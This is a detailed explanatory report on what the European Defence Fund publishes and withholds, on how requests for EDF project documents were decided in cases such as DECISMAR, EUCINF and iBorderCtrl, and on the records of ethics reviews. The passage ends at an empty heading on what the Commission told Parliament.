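# Transparency and secrecy in European Defence Fund projects and results

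## What the fund publishes and what it keeps closed

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's programme for joint military research and development. It runs from 2021 to 2027 and pays groups of companies, universities and research institutes from different countries to develop defence technology, from early research through design and prototypes to testing and certification. It does not pay for weapons production. Its legal basis is *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), or the EDF Regulation. The fund's stated purpose is to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and innovative, and so give the EU more freedom to act on its own.

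Two smaller pilots preceded the fund. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR, 2017 to 2019) had €90 million and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP, 2019 to 2020) had €500 million, according to Clapp's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*. No EDF project had finished when the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported on its mid-term review of the fund in June 2025. Most of the concrete outcomes in that report, *The European Defence Fund* (2025), came from the pilots.

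Official documents give different figures for the fund's budget. The EDF Regulation, in its consolidated version of December 2025, gives €9.453 billion, while the Commission works with €7.3 billion. The longer staff paper behind the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) explains the lower figure. The fund started with about €8 billion, gave up roughly €2.2 billion to other programmes, including satellite communications and ammunition production, and received €1.5 billion under an EU scheme for strategic technologies. The Regulation's figure adds the €1.5 billion to the original budget without subtracting the money that went to other programmes.

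A consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three countries. The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, and small and medium-sized firms make up 43% of the 1,366 separate participants the Commission counted in early 2025. Large contractors still appear most often. Clapp lists 85 projects for Thales of France and 60 for Leonardo of Italy. DG DEFIS, the Commission department for defence industry and space, manages the fund and scores proposals with help from outside experts. A committee of national representatives then votes on the awards.

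The Commission received 140 proposals in 2021. It received 612 in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The 2026 applicants are competing for €1.006 billion and should hear the results by March 2027. The first three rounds of calls produced 162 projects, and the 2024 round added 62 more, worth €910 million.

### Classified, sensitive or simply unpublished

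Most of the secrecy around these projects rests on two definitions in the European Union's EDF Regulation. "Classified information" carries a formal secrecy marking because its unauthorised disclosure could harm the EU or a member state. The lowest EU marking is RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED. "Sensitive information" is a wider category that includes classified information, anything else that EU or national law requires someone to protect, and anything that needs protection for the privacy or security of a person or company. A firm's design data can therefore be sensitive without being classified.

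A deliverable is a report, design, prototype or other output that the consortium must produce under its grant agreement. The Regulation contains no general duty to publish deliverables, so even one that meets neither definition, such as an ordinary progress report, stays unpublished until someone decides to release it.

Neither classified deliverables nor unclassified, unpublished ones are available to the public, but the obstacles to access differ. A reader of classified material needs official authorisation and a demonstrable need to know, and the Commission may not have the power to lower the classification on its own. Access to an unclassified deliverable depends on whether an exception in the EU's law on public access to documents applies.

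Member states have most of the control over classification levels. When a project generates classified information, the governments of the countries where the recipients are based decide which authority is the originator of that information, responsible for its marking and any later change to it. Those governments may also write a security framework for the project, setting out how participants must protect and handle classified material. If they do not, the Commission writes one under its own security rules. The framework must be in place before anyone signs the grant agreement.

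There are practical reasons for leaving this to governments. National armed forces are the only buyers and users of the technology, so they would bear the consequences of any weakness in it. Entities controlled by countries outside the programme, or by owners based there, take part in 24% of the projects. For each such entity, the host government has to approve guarantees that the foreign owner cannot reach sensitive information. Some firms that had stayed out of the fund told the Commission that they feared leaks of their intellectual property.

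### From call to grant agreement

The table below covers a project's documents from the call to the final results. It leaves out the consortium because its members write most of the documents. Security and export rules can still stop one partner from passing material to another.

| Document | Public | Member states | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work programme and call | Full text | Help to draft the work programme and vote on it | Adopts the work programme and issues the call |
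| Proposal | Closed | No access to the full text | Full text, shared with security-cleared experts |
| Evaluation reports and draft award decision | Closed | Vote on the draft award in committee | Full text |
| Grant agreement | Closed, but the Commission issues a factsheet on the project | May set the security framework | Full text |
| Deliverables | Only what the consortium or the Commission releases | No reporting duty towards them, but they may appoint a project manager | Access, unless the security framework restricts it |
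| Results of research projects | Only what the owners or the Commission release | The special report | Access for justified policy purposes |
| Results of development projects | Only what the owners or the Commission release | Negotiated access for governments that co-finance | No general right of access in the Regulation |

The opening stage is fairly transparent. National experts and Commission staff prepare the work programme in closed meetings and through a secured online workspace, but the finished text is public. It describes the research topics and, where appropriate, what the technology should be able to do.

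Secrecy begins at the application stage. Applicants submit their proposals as encrypted files, and the Commission handles them as "sensitive non-classified", citing the nature of a defence programme. The outside experts who read them must hold a security clearance at the level of CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL, one grade above RESTREINT, and the Commission keeps their names secret. Project officers said that the clearance requirement excludes useful people, such as former defence staff who now work freelance.

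Member states cannot read full proposals either. Development projects usually need national money on top of the EU grant, so governments complained about this during the European Commission's evaluation. They said that without the proposals they could not tell what results they might obtain, which made it harder to plan their contributions.

The Commission protects the evaluation papers more strictly than the proposals. It classifies the evaluation reports and draft award decisions as RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED until the committee has approved the awards and the applicants have been told the outcome. The classification then expires, unlike the general confidentiality of the file, but this does not oblige anyone to publish the reports.

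Independent observers also report on each round of evaluation, and their reports are marked SENSITIVE. In the public staff paper, officials quote the observers' praise for the process, including the phrase "high quality". They also mention recommendations to merge some of the award criteria, but decline to name the criteria because of the marking on the reports. Naming them seems unlikely to reveal any military secret, since the criteria appear in the EDF Regulation. The Commission may have good reasons for protecting the reports as a whole, but here the marking kept a point of ordinary administration out of a public evaluation.

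Selected consortia then negotiate their grant agreements, including the security framework, any conditions for ethically sensitive work and the rules on academic papers from research projects. For the 2023 calls, it took an average of 213 days from the announcement of results to signature, compared with 147 days for the 2021 calls. Applicants and governments complained that they lacked suitable means and procedures for settling security and co-financing, both of which must be in place before signature. Small firms also complained that they learn the security terms only at this stage, after they have estimated their costs, and may then have to pay for clearances, secure storage and encryption software.

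### Who receives the results

The companies and institutes that produce a result generally own it. For research projects, the European Union's EDF Regulation makes one exception: the EU owns the results of work it buys through public procurement. For development projects, the EU does not own the resulting products or claim any intellectual property in them. Industry regards keeping the rights as a condition of taking part, since defence companies invest their own money in research.

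Governments do receive a summary of research projects, the "special report". In it the consortium has to describe:

- the aims, basic principles and outcomes of the research
- the tests performed and the basic properties of the result
- the potential benefits and possible defence applications
- the expected route from research to development
- who owns the intellectual property, though not its content

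This is probably the most informative document on what a research project achieved. The Commission passes it to the national authorities of member states and associated countries (non-EU countries that take part in the fund, such as Norway), but only once confidentiality obligations are in place. Those authorities may use it only for purposes connected with their armed forces, security services or intelligence services. The Regulation gives the public no access to it. Development projects, which receive about two thirds of the fund's money, do not have to produce one.

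EU institutions have a separate right to the results of research projects, free of charge, if they can show that they need them to develop, implement or monitor EU policy. As worded, this right should cover the European Parliament as well as the Commission, at least for matters within the Parliament's competence. The information that the Commission must regularly send the Parliament is more limited, consisting of annual progress reports and the conclusions of the evaluations. The official indicators used in that reporting count things such as participants, projects, patents and jobs, but none measures how well a technology works. Clapp notes that the Parliament has consistently asked for stronger oversight of the fund.

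The Commission funds the projects, but its project officers told the evaluators that lack of access to deliverables was a considerable challenge. One cause is that the Commission has accepted some security frameworks under which it does not receive project documents and results by default. In those cases, the coordinator reports first to the member states and then separately to the Commission. The Regulation requires such frameworks to let the Commission obtain the information it needs, but officials describe having less access than this in practice.

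Export control rules can require a transfer licence to move defence-related information from one EU country to another, even between partners in the same project. Some consortia could not exchange documents or release reports to the Commission because they lacked these licences, which caused delays of 10 to 18 months.

These gaps make it harder to judge the fund's effects. According to the European Commission's staff paper, officials found it hard to measure what the grants had changed, partly because defence data is confidential and partly because the projects were young. No beneficiaries answered the evaluators' questionnaire items on patents and other intellectual property. Officials also reported trouble tracking results after projects end. Their proposed improvements include better monitoring data and more help for firms that handle classified material, but not publishing more about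 results.

### Factsheets and the duty to publicise

The EDF Regulation requires both funding recipients and the Commission to inform the public. Recipients must acknowledge the EU's money and give "coherent, effective and proportionate targeted information" to audiences that include the media and the public. The Commission must itself communicate about the fund, its projects and their results. Both duties concern visibility, and neither entitles a reader to a technical report. A consortium can meet its duty with a press release and the EU flag on a trade fair stand.

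For most projects, the main public source is the factsheet, a short description that the Commission issues after selecting a project. The factsheet omits subcontractors. This matters for accountability because the Regulation's definition of subcontractors covers firms that take at least 10% of a project's eligible costs and firms that may need access to classified information. The omission may also affect how companies organise themselves, as it was one explanation the Commission heard for unwieldy consortia, some with more than 50 partners.

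An artificial intelligence project from the EDIDP pilot shows how little the public may learn even about a success. Under the name AI4DEF, a consortium developed software for autonomous surveillance and threat recognition. The European Commission reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using it. That is a significant claim, and the account of it takes up a single sentence. The sentence tells a reader:

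- what the software is for, in general terms
- that the technology has left the laboratory
- which country's forces use it

It does not say what kinds of sensor feed the software, how often it mistakes a civilian object for a threat, who tested it and under what conditions, or what an operator does with its output. Some of these details would help an enemy, so there is a strong case for withholding them in wartime. Others, such as whether anyone outside the consortium tested the software, seem less risky to publish.

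### What the 2025 and 2026 amendments changed

EU legislators have amended the EDF Regulation twice since the evaluation. The first amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025), changed the provisions on associated countries, disruptive technologies and combining money from different sources. It did not change those on ethics, classification, ownership or publicity.

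Ukraine is now on the list of associated countries, whose authorities have the same right to special reports as those of member states. In October 2026 the Commission still described the necessary association agreement as close to entering into force. The Commission also halved the length of applications for calls on disruptive technologies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine’s involvement*. Those proposals will therefore contain less information.

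The second amendment was part of the "defence omnibus", a package meant to speed up defence investment. The European Commission proposed it in June 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/2382 of 21 October 2026, published on 3 November, according to *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation.

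The main change to the flow of information in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns governments that co-finance development projects. The Commission had proposed giving them access to the results on fair terms. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a weaker rule, under which the government and the consortium must negotiate with a view to access. A government may use that access to assess the results and plan its own defence, but it gains no ownership of the intellectual property. It cannot access know-how that a company brought into the project unless that know-how is strictly necessary for understanding the results and its owner consents.

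Two smaller changes may reduce what the Commission knows or holds. Under the old rules, a consortium had to notify the Commission before transferring ownership of development results to a country or company outside the programme, however long after the project. The agreed text limits that duty to transfers within three years of the final payment. It also drops the ban on delegating the selection of projects to other bodies, such as the European Defence Agency, which already manages some grants. An agency could therefore hold the evaluation papers instead of the Commission, although the same evaluation rules would apply. The agreed text does not change the articles on ethics, classified information or publicity.

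## How requests for project documents are decided

People who want to know more about a project than its factsheet contains can ask the Commission for the documents. *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in the EU a right of access to documents that the institutions hold, including those they received from others. The right therefore covers a consortium's proposal and its grant agreement. EU agencies follow the same rules, so people could still request the evaluation papers if the European Defence Agency took over the selection of projects.

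The right of access covers only existing documents that the institution holds, as the European Ombudsman (2025) points out in a guide to the rules. (The Ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about EU institutions and makes non-binding findings.) This limit matters for defence projects because the Commission does not receive every deliverable.

### From registration to appeal

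Applicants have to describe the documents precisely enough for staff to find them, but they do not have to say why they want them. Each Commission department handles its own first replies (European Commission, 2025), so most EDF requests go to DG DEFIS. The department has 15 working days from registration to release the documents or explain its refusal. In exceptional cases, such as a request for a very large number of documents, it can take another 15 working days if it tells the applicant in advance and gives detailed reasons. It may also ask the applicant to narrow the request, as a "fair solution" under the Regulation.

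An applicant who gets a full or partial refusal, or no reply, can file a confirmatory application asking the Commission to reconsider. After a refusal, the applicant must file within 15 working days. The Secretariat-General, the Commission's central administrative department, handles this second stage and consults other departments, including the Legal Service. It has 15 working days to reply, again with a possible extension of 15 more. If it misses the deadline, its silence legally counts as a refusal.

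The applicant can then go to court or complain to the Ombudsman. A court action must begin within two months and requires a lawyer, but the judges can annul the refusal. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, requires no lawyer and can be filed within two years. The Ombudsman can read the withheld documents and recommend their release, but cannot order it.

### What the Commission may withhold

The Regulation lists the interests that justify a refusal. For some of them, the institution must also ask whether the public has an overriding interest in seeing the document.

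| Protected interest | Can a public interest in disclosure outweigh it? |
|---|---|
| Public security, defence and military matters, international relations, economic policy | No |
| Privacy and personal data | Only if the applicant shows a specific public need for the data |
| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Yes |
| Court proceedings, legal advice, inspections, investigations and audits | Yes |
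| Internal decision-making | Yes, and the harm from disclosure must be serious |

The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would harm defence, however useful the document might be to the public. The Ombudsman's guide mentions one possible exception, for information on emissions into the environment, but this will seldom help someone asking about surveillance software.

To refuse a request, the institution must point to a specific and reasonably foreseeable risk, not just a connection with defence, and explain it well enough for the applicant to understand the refusal. However, the EU courts give institutions wide discretion in judging that risk. In case law collected by Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, the judges refer to the "complex and delicate nature" of such decisions and the very general wording of the exceptions. The Ombudsman therefore looks only for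 a "manifest error", meaning that the institution's assessment was plainly wrong, and does not consider whether someone else would have released the document.

Applicants have more room to argue over commercial interests, which include know-how, prices and technical details in bids. Once information is more than five years old, an institution can no longer presume that it is commercially sensitive and must give specific reasons to withhold it. Applicants can also argue that the public interest should prevail, but a general appeal to transparency will fail. A public interest argument succeeded in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, which concerned access to harmonised standards, the technical standards that form part of EU law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights summarises the case in *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024).

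If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. Partial release is possible even when defence is at issue. In a case that reached the European Ombudsman in 2024, the EU's diplomatic service withheld all of an audit report, on defence and other grounds, but released more of a second document after the applicant asked for a review.

An institution can sometimes skip the document-by-document check by relying on a "general presumption" that every document of a certain type is confidential. The EU courts have accepted this for state aid files and ongoing infringement proceedings against member states, though people requesting access can try to rebut it. The Ombudsman's guide does not include grant applications among its examples. However, the Commission can argue against releasing almost any application on the ground that rivals could copy the text in later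 calls.

Formal classification changes the procedure only for documents marked CONFIDENTIEL or higher, which cannot be released without the originator's consent. The Regulation calls these "sensitive documents", a much narrower category than "sensitive information" in the EDF Regulation. The Commission applies the ordinary exceptions to documents marked RESTREINT.

### The DECISMAR refusal

In May 2022 an Italian investigative journalist asked for detailed descriptions of the technology and equipment funded by the two precursor programmes. The European Ombudsman's *Cinneadh maidir le diúltú an Choimisiúin Eorpaigh rochtain phoiblí a thabhairt*, the decision of 14 March 2023 in case 1980/2022/NH, deals with the European Commission's refusal to give public access.

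The Commission said the request covered too many documents, and the journalist agreed to limit it to the largest project funded so far. The Commission then identified two documents, the proposal and the grant agreement for DECISMAR, an EDIDP project to upgrade maritime surveillance by combining existing equipment with new technology. It is doubtful that DECISMAR was the largest project, because it cost only €7.86 million in total, the two programmes were worth €590 million together, and the decision does not compare it with other projects.

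The Commission refused to release either document, even in part, and confirmed this after the journalist asked for a review in June. It gave three reasons:

- The documents described a secure computer system for maritime surveillance, and criminals or terrorists could use the information to weaken Europe's defences.
- The proposal contained the consortium's know-how, which other applicants could copy in future calls.
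- Both documents contained names, job titles and signatures.

The journalist replied that citizens should be able to check whether the technology they pay for works. He complained to the Ombudsman in November 2022. Her staff inspected both documents at the Commission's premises and confirmed that the Commission had described them accurately. She found no manifest error in its defence argument and therefore no maladministration. Because one valid exception was enough to refuse access, she did not examine the commercial and privacy arguments. She also could not weigh the journalist's argument about public spending, since no public interest can override the defence exception. She noted that the Commission had published a factsheet.

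The inspection was a safeguard because people outside the Commission read the documents and confirmed that they contained sensitive military information. It did not assess whether the project was worth its cost, which was the journalist's concern. The Ombudsman also said little about partial access. Grant agreements usually contain standard terms on payment and reporting as well as technical annexes, and the Ombudsman did not explain why the Commission could not release the standard terms.

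In a case outside the fund, the European Ombudsman examined individual documents more closely. She accepted that the format of some could identify a contractor and endanger its staff, but objected to extensive redactions to the contract and grant application.

### The EUCINF request

EUCINF, the European Cyber and Information Warfare Toolbox, is an EDF project. Antoine Hasday, an independent French journalist, requested all documentation on it through AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests and the replies to them.

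- **29 June 2023:** Hasday sends the request, and the Commission registers it the same day. The reply is due by 20 July.
- **July 2023:** DG DEFIS says that it has not gathered everything it needs and extends the deadline to 10 August.
- **August 2023:** The new deadline passes without a reply. After a reminder, DG DEFIS sends a list of the documents it has identified and releases one of them, the text of a 2022 call for proposals that was already public.
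- **28 August 2023:** Hasday files a confirmatory application. He asks for redacted versions of the other documents, including the grant agreements.
- **September 2023:** The Secretariat-General extends its deadline from 18 September to 9 October, citing internal consultations.
- **23 October 2023:** Hasday asks when he can expect an answer. The Secretariat-General apologises and says that it cannot give a date.
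- **December 2023:** With the reply two months overdue, Hasday asks whether he should complain to the Ombudsman. The Secretariat-General apologises again but does not answer the question.
- **18 March 2024:** The Commission adopts its final decision, C(2024)1924. The covering email does not give the outcome.

The procedure took almost nine months, and the final decision came more than five months after the extended deadline. Hasday could have complained to the Ombudsman or gone to court in October, because the missed deadline counted as a refusal. But he would have done so without knowing the Commission's full reasons for refusing.

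The list of documents was useful because it let him request particular papers in his second application. The Ombudsman regards such lists as good practice. The released call text contained nothing about EUCINF that he could not already have read.

A second request, *PROTEAS project* (Hasday, 2023), was for documents on a deployable command post for special forces. DG DEFIS again released only the 2022 call text, and the Commission again missed its extended deadline for the review. It adopted its final decisions on both requests on the same day.

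### How common the delays are

Delay is a problem across the European Commission, not only in defence. In 2024 the Commission received 6,938 initial requests and 641 confirmatory applications, the latter up 7% from the year before. It sent 514 replies to confirmatory applications that year.

About 70% of the Ombudsman's inquiries into the Commission's handling of access requests concern delay, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that the Commission receives a "colossal number of requests" and answers as quickly and fully as its resources allow. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said in April 2026 that she would consider an inquiry on her own initiative if matters had not improved by the end of the year.

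The European Ombudsman's inquiries into public access took an average of 104 working days in 2025, or about five months, on top of the time applicants had already spent waiting for the Commission. Under a fast-track procedure, her office aims to open an inquiry within five working days of registering a complaint. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a request for the minutes of a cybersecurity group in which the Commission took almost a year to answer the confirmatory application and then granted wide access.

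A more recent case shows that a delayed review can overturn a complete refusal. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request* (June 2026) concerned a request for documents about a university's expenses in a civil project on cancer diagnosis. In September 2025 the Commission withheld all ten documents to protect the university's commercial interests. In May 2026, more than five months after a deadline set by the Ombudsman, it released most of their contents, including the information it had called commercially sensitive. The Ombudsman found nothing to justify the delay.

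### Requests about how the fund is run

Other applicants have asked about the management of the fund instead of individual projects. In August 2023, Alexander Fanta of the investigative outlet Follow the Money requested an internal audit report on whether DG DEFIS was ready to manage the EDF (Fanta 2023, *Report on preparedness of DG DEFIS*). The Commission's Internal Audit Service did not register his request until 6 September, after he had supplied a postal address, so the 15 working days for a reply started more than a week after he wrote.

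The service refused under the exception for audits, which a public interest can override. It relied on a general presumption that an audit report stays confidential until the auditors have approved the department's response to their recommendations. Fanta objected that approval could take an indefinite time. He cited *Homoki v Commission*, in which he said the General Court had rejected a presumption that depended on an uncertain and possibly distant event. The Commission adopted its final decision on 28 February 2024, over three months after its extended deadline. AsktheEU lists the request as refused, although Fanta thanked the Commission for its "well-reasoned reply".

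A request for papers on the fund's annual work programmes produced much more. In August 2025 Susanna Ahonen (2025) asked for preparatory documents from 2021 to 2025, including papers on meetings with lobbyists. DG DEFIS called the scope "excessive and inaccurate" and asked about her objective and specific interest, although the Regulation does not require applicants to give reasons. It also directed her to the public register of committee proceedings, which lists agendas, summary records and voting results.

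Ahonen narrowed the request to the Commission's preparatory papers and the programme committee's agendas, records and votes from 2021 to 2023. DG DEFIS then sent her an 18.6-megabyte archive. Her request produced far more than either of Hasday's, although the archive's size does not show how much text the department had blacked out. Papers on setting priorities probably contain less technical detail than a grant agreement, and some of the committee material already had to appear in the public register.

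Applicants may soon have a stronger case for obtaining documents that show how individual governments voted or argued. In February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a ruling against the Commission for withholding member states' positions in a committee on plants, animals and food, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission should have made public positions taken by Member States*. But the Commission could still argue that disclosing a government's position in the EDF committee would reveal a military need.

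### The courts and a civil AI project

The most detailed court rulings on access to EU-funded AI research concern iBorderCtrl, a civil project. Its consortium received about €4.5 million to develop border control technology, including software meant to detect lies from travellers' facial expressions. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and politician, requested the project's documents. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released one document in full and one in part, according to *EU*, a commentary by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. It withheld many others to protect the companies' commercial interests.

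The General Court partly annulled that decision in *Breyer v REA* in December 2021. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the agency had failed to decide on the part of the request concerning papers on the project's authorisation. The judges also held that a consortium's "confidential" marking is a sign that a document may be commercially sensitive, but that the agency still has to examine each document. The agency could withhold assessments of this particular technology and the consortium's solutions, but not general discussion of questions that any such system would raise.

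Breyer then received many documents with considerable redactions. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the withheld material included the system's components, its risk of false positives and much of the ethical and legal assessment. The court also made him pay part of the agency's costs because he had recovered the blacked-out text of one document and put it online before the ruling.

Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should have prevailed, and lost in September 2023. The Court of Justice nevertheless corrected parts of the lower court's reasoning, according to *Breyer Case*, a note by the law firm DeBandt. The Court accepted that public funding can create a genuine interest in disclosure, but not one that automatically outweighs commercial interests. It rejected the idea that access for EU institutions and governments can replace public access, since officials have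 to keep what they receive confidential. It also held that a project's duty to respect fundamental rights does not prove that the project respects them, and cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check.

In his press release on the appeal, *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer presents the rulings as a precedent for access to ongoing research as well as finished projects. For EDF projects, the rulings' usefulness depends on why the Commission refuses access. If it relies on commercial interests alone, an applicant can use *Breyer* to demand a proper examination of each document and to argue that confidential reports to governments are no substitute for public access. The applicant would have one advantage over Breyer, because the General Court found that the civil programme's rules on disseminating results already served the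 public interest in them, whereas the EDF Regulation has no general duty to publish deliverables.

If the Commission can show a risk to defence, these public interest arguments do not apply. The applicant can still insist on a proper examination and on the release of any harmless parts, but must do so without seeing the document.

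## What is known about the ethics review

Campaign groups have made several requests for documents from projects' ethics reviews, in which the Commission checks that a proposal respects the law and ethical principles before it signs a grant. These documents may contain less technical detail than a proposal or a design, but they can still reveal what a system does and what its weaknesses are.

### The procedure under Article 7

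Article 7 of the EU's EDF Regulation requires every project to comply with EU, national and international law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Projects must also follow ethical principles "also reflected in" that law. This wording seems to tie ethics closely to existing law, so a reviewer with purely moral objections to a lawful weapon would find little support in it.

The consortium first assesses the ethics of its own proposal. The Commission and outside experts use this self-assessment to screen for serious ethical issues, and they carry out a fuller assessment "where appropriate". If sensitive work can go ahead only under certain conditions, the grant agreement must set them out. The Commission must reject a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable.

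A separate rule makes some projects ineligible regardless of the ethics review, including any that would develop weapons banned by international law. In the 2024 round, the Commission planned to check eligibility first and then screen all projects for ethics, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Record-breaking industrial interest under the 2024 round of the European Defence Fund*.

The Regulation does not prescribe a format for the records, but each step should leave something in writing.

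| Step | Record it should create | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The consortium's account of the ethical issues | Consortium and Commission |
| Screening | A finding on whether the proposal raises serious issues | Commission |
| Assessment, where needed | The reviewers' conclusions and any conditions | Commission |
| Grant agreement | The conditions for ethically sensitive work | Consortium and Commission |
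| Approval by ethics committees or data protection authorities | The approval itself, before the relevant work starts | Participants, and the Commission if it asks |
| Rejection | The decision to refuse the proposal | Commission and applicant |

The approvals from ethics committees and data protection authorities are the hardest to obtain through an access request, because participants keep them and give them to the Commission only if it asks.

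The Regulation also requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", but the Commission does not publish the results of the screenings. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman asks for more information on ethics rules* (December 2022) noted that neither the results nor the experts' names are public, and concluded that "an important element of public scrutiny is missing".

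Critics also object to the role of the self-assessment. In *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024), a report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona, Pere Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and asks how outside reviewers can reach a different view if they know only what the applicant has declared. The Regulation requires experts with a variety of backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics, and they may notice problems an applicant has missed. But it does not specify what they must read besides the self-assessment.

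Brunet also points to the Commission's general guidance for EU grants. The guidance "highly" recommends an ethics adviser or advisory board for projects that may raise significant ethics risks, and it allows the Commission to make one a condition of the grant. Brunet believes five of the six large EDF projects he studied fit that description, but he found no guarantee that the Commission had imposed the condition on any of them.

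### Summary reports from the PADR pilot

The best evidence of what reviewers write comes from PADR, the research pilot that the European Defence Agency managed. Three evaluators examined the ethical, legal and societal aspects of each proposal and wrote individual reports. A summary report then set out the conclusions they all agreed on.

In April 2019 Vredesactie, a Belgian peace organisation, asked the agency for the reviews of all PADR proposals. The agency identified 24 documents, including 15 summary reports from the 2017 and 2018 calls. It released three documents in full and the other 21 with personal data and commercial information blacked out. Vredesactie challenged the commercial redactions, but not the removal of personal data, and complained to the Ombudsman in August.

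The agency argued that the reports would reveal companies' know-how. It was especially concerned about rejected applicants, who might want to reuse their ideas and whose reputations could suffer if the rejection became known. It pointed out that the public could already read abstracts of funded projects on its website.

In November 2019 the European Ombudsman proposed a solution that treated the documents differently:

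- **Summary reports on funded projects:** the agency should release much more, because the public has an interest in knowing how and why the EU spent the money and whether the necessary safeguards exist.
- **Details of unfunded proposals:** the agency could withhold them, because disclosure might damage the applicants and no public money was involved.
- **Individual evaluators' reports:** these should stay closed, because publication could expose evaluators to pressure and lead them to censor themselves.

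The European Ombudsman's staff found that the abstracts on the website matched those in the reports. But the reports also identified weaknesses in some projects and safeguards that the companies should put in place. The Ombudsman could not see how releasing this information about funded projects would harm any valid commercial interest. The agency accepted her proposal and gave Vredesactie almost unrestricted access to the reports, according to her *Decision in case 1529/2019/MIG* of March 2020.

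The Ombudsman could weigh the public interest because the agency had not argued that releasing the reports would endanger defence. The Commission could still invoke the defence exception for an EDF ethics report.

The solution also limited outsiders to reviews of successful proposals. They can read what safeguards the reviewers wanted but cannot compare these cases with any that the reviewers considered unacceptable.

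### The yes-or-no check in EDIDP

Vredesactie tried again in May 2020, this time with the EDIDP development pilot. It asked the Commission for its reviews of whether projects complied with international law, and for documents on the procedure. Compliance was a condition of funding. Applicants had to declare that they met it, and the Commission and outside experts checked the declaration against the details of the proposal.

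The Commission first replied that the evaluation was still under way. After Vredesactie asked it to reconsider, it identified three kinds of document covering 40 proposals: the applicants' forms, its own assessments and the experts' individual reports. It refused to release any of them. It argued that many of the technologies were at an advanced stage and that member states would probably use them with or without EU money, so the evaluations could expose weaknesses in future equipment. It also regarded information on legal compliance as commercially sensitive, partly because releasing it could affect a company's public image.

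The European Ombudsman's staff inspected two proposals, the related entries in the Commission's system and one expert's assessment. According to the Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1839/2020/OAM* (March 2021), the only information on international law was a yes-or-no conclusion, which a project officer recorded by putting an "X" in a cell. The sample was small, but Commission officials confirmed that they recorded no reasons when the answer was yes.

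The Ombudsman found no maladministration. The proposals contained sensitive military information, which the Commission could withhold. Releasing the marks would not have harmed defence, but people would have learned only what they already knew, that the Commission considered the funded projects lawful. However, she called the lack of a detailed assessment "a cause for some concern".

In the PADR case, the agency was withholding its written reasons, but in EDIDP even full access would not have revealed why the Commission thought a drone or a surveillance system complied with the law. An auditor or a later official could not easily reconstruct its reasoning either.

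Vredesactie also referred to Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges governments to review the legality of new weapons. So even if the Commission's check is thin, a government may still examine a weapon before its army uses it. But that review may come much later, after the EU has spent its money.

The Ombudsman welcomed the ethics assessment that legislators were then planning for the EDF. She suggested that the Commission set up an adequate procedure and be as open as possible about the results.

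### The request about 101 EDF projects

The European Network Against the Arms Trade (ENAAT), a campaign network, tested the new system on 28 May 2024. In *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, it asked for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 calls, and on the review procedures.

DG DEFIS identified four documents, according to Brunet:

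- the EDF guide for applicants, which was already public
- a guidance note on international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, from November 2021
- a second guidance note on the same subject, from November 2023
- a document on the EDF's methodology

The department refused access to the two notes and the methodology, saying disclosure would seriously undermine the Commission's decision-making. ENAAT replied that the public interest should prevail, because people needed evidence that the EU was developing new weapons lawfully. It also wrote that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, had promised members of the European Parliament the greatest possible transparency on ethics checks.

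On 1 August 2024 the Secretariat-General released all three documents. The whole procedure took just over nine weeks, and the decision arrived before the extended deadline, unlike the decisions on Hasday's requests. Brunet writes that the Secretariat-General agreed with ENAAT's arguments, but the documents disappointed him. He describes them as basically lists of treaties and references that lack the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. His report draws on ENAAT's own research, so it gives the applicant's side.

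The Commission did not identify any reviews of individual projects, although ENAAT had explicitly asked for them. Brunet's account gives no reason. Some such records probably existed, because the Commission had told Parliament in April 2024 that all EDF proposals underwent an ethics review, and that one of the 101 projects, the fighter cockpit project EPIIC, had ethics conditions. The Commission later listed the ethics screening procedures among the data sources for its interim evaluation of the fund.

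DG DEFIS may have read the request as mainly about procedure, or the results may be scattered through evaluation files and grant agreements instead of filed as separate reviews. Either could explain the omission but would not justify it if the Commission held documents that fell within the request. In the PADR case, the European Ombudsman told the European Defence Agency that it should have identified the individual evaluators' reports in its first reply, even though she agreed that the reports should not be disclosed.

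ENAAT's confirmatory application asked only for the three withheld documents, so its success did not settle whether the Commission would have to release a project's ethics review. The Ombudsman's staff could find out what records exist by inspecting a sample of files, as they did for EDIDP.

### What the Commission told Parliament

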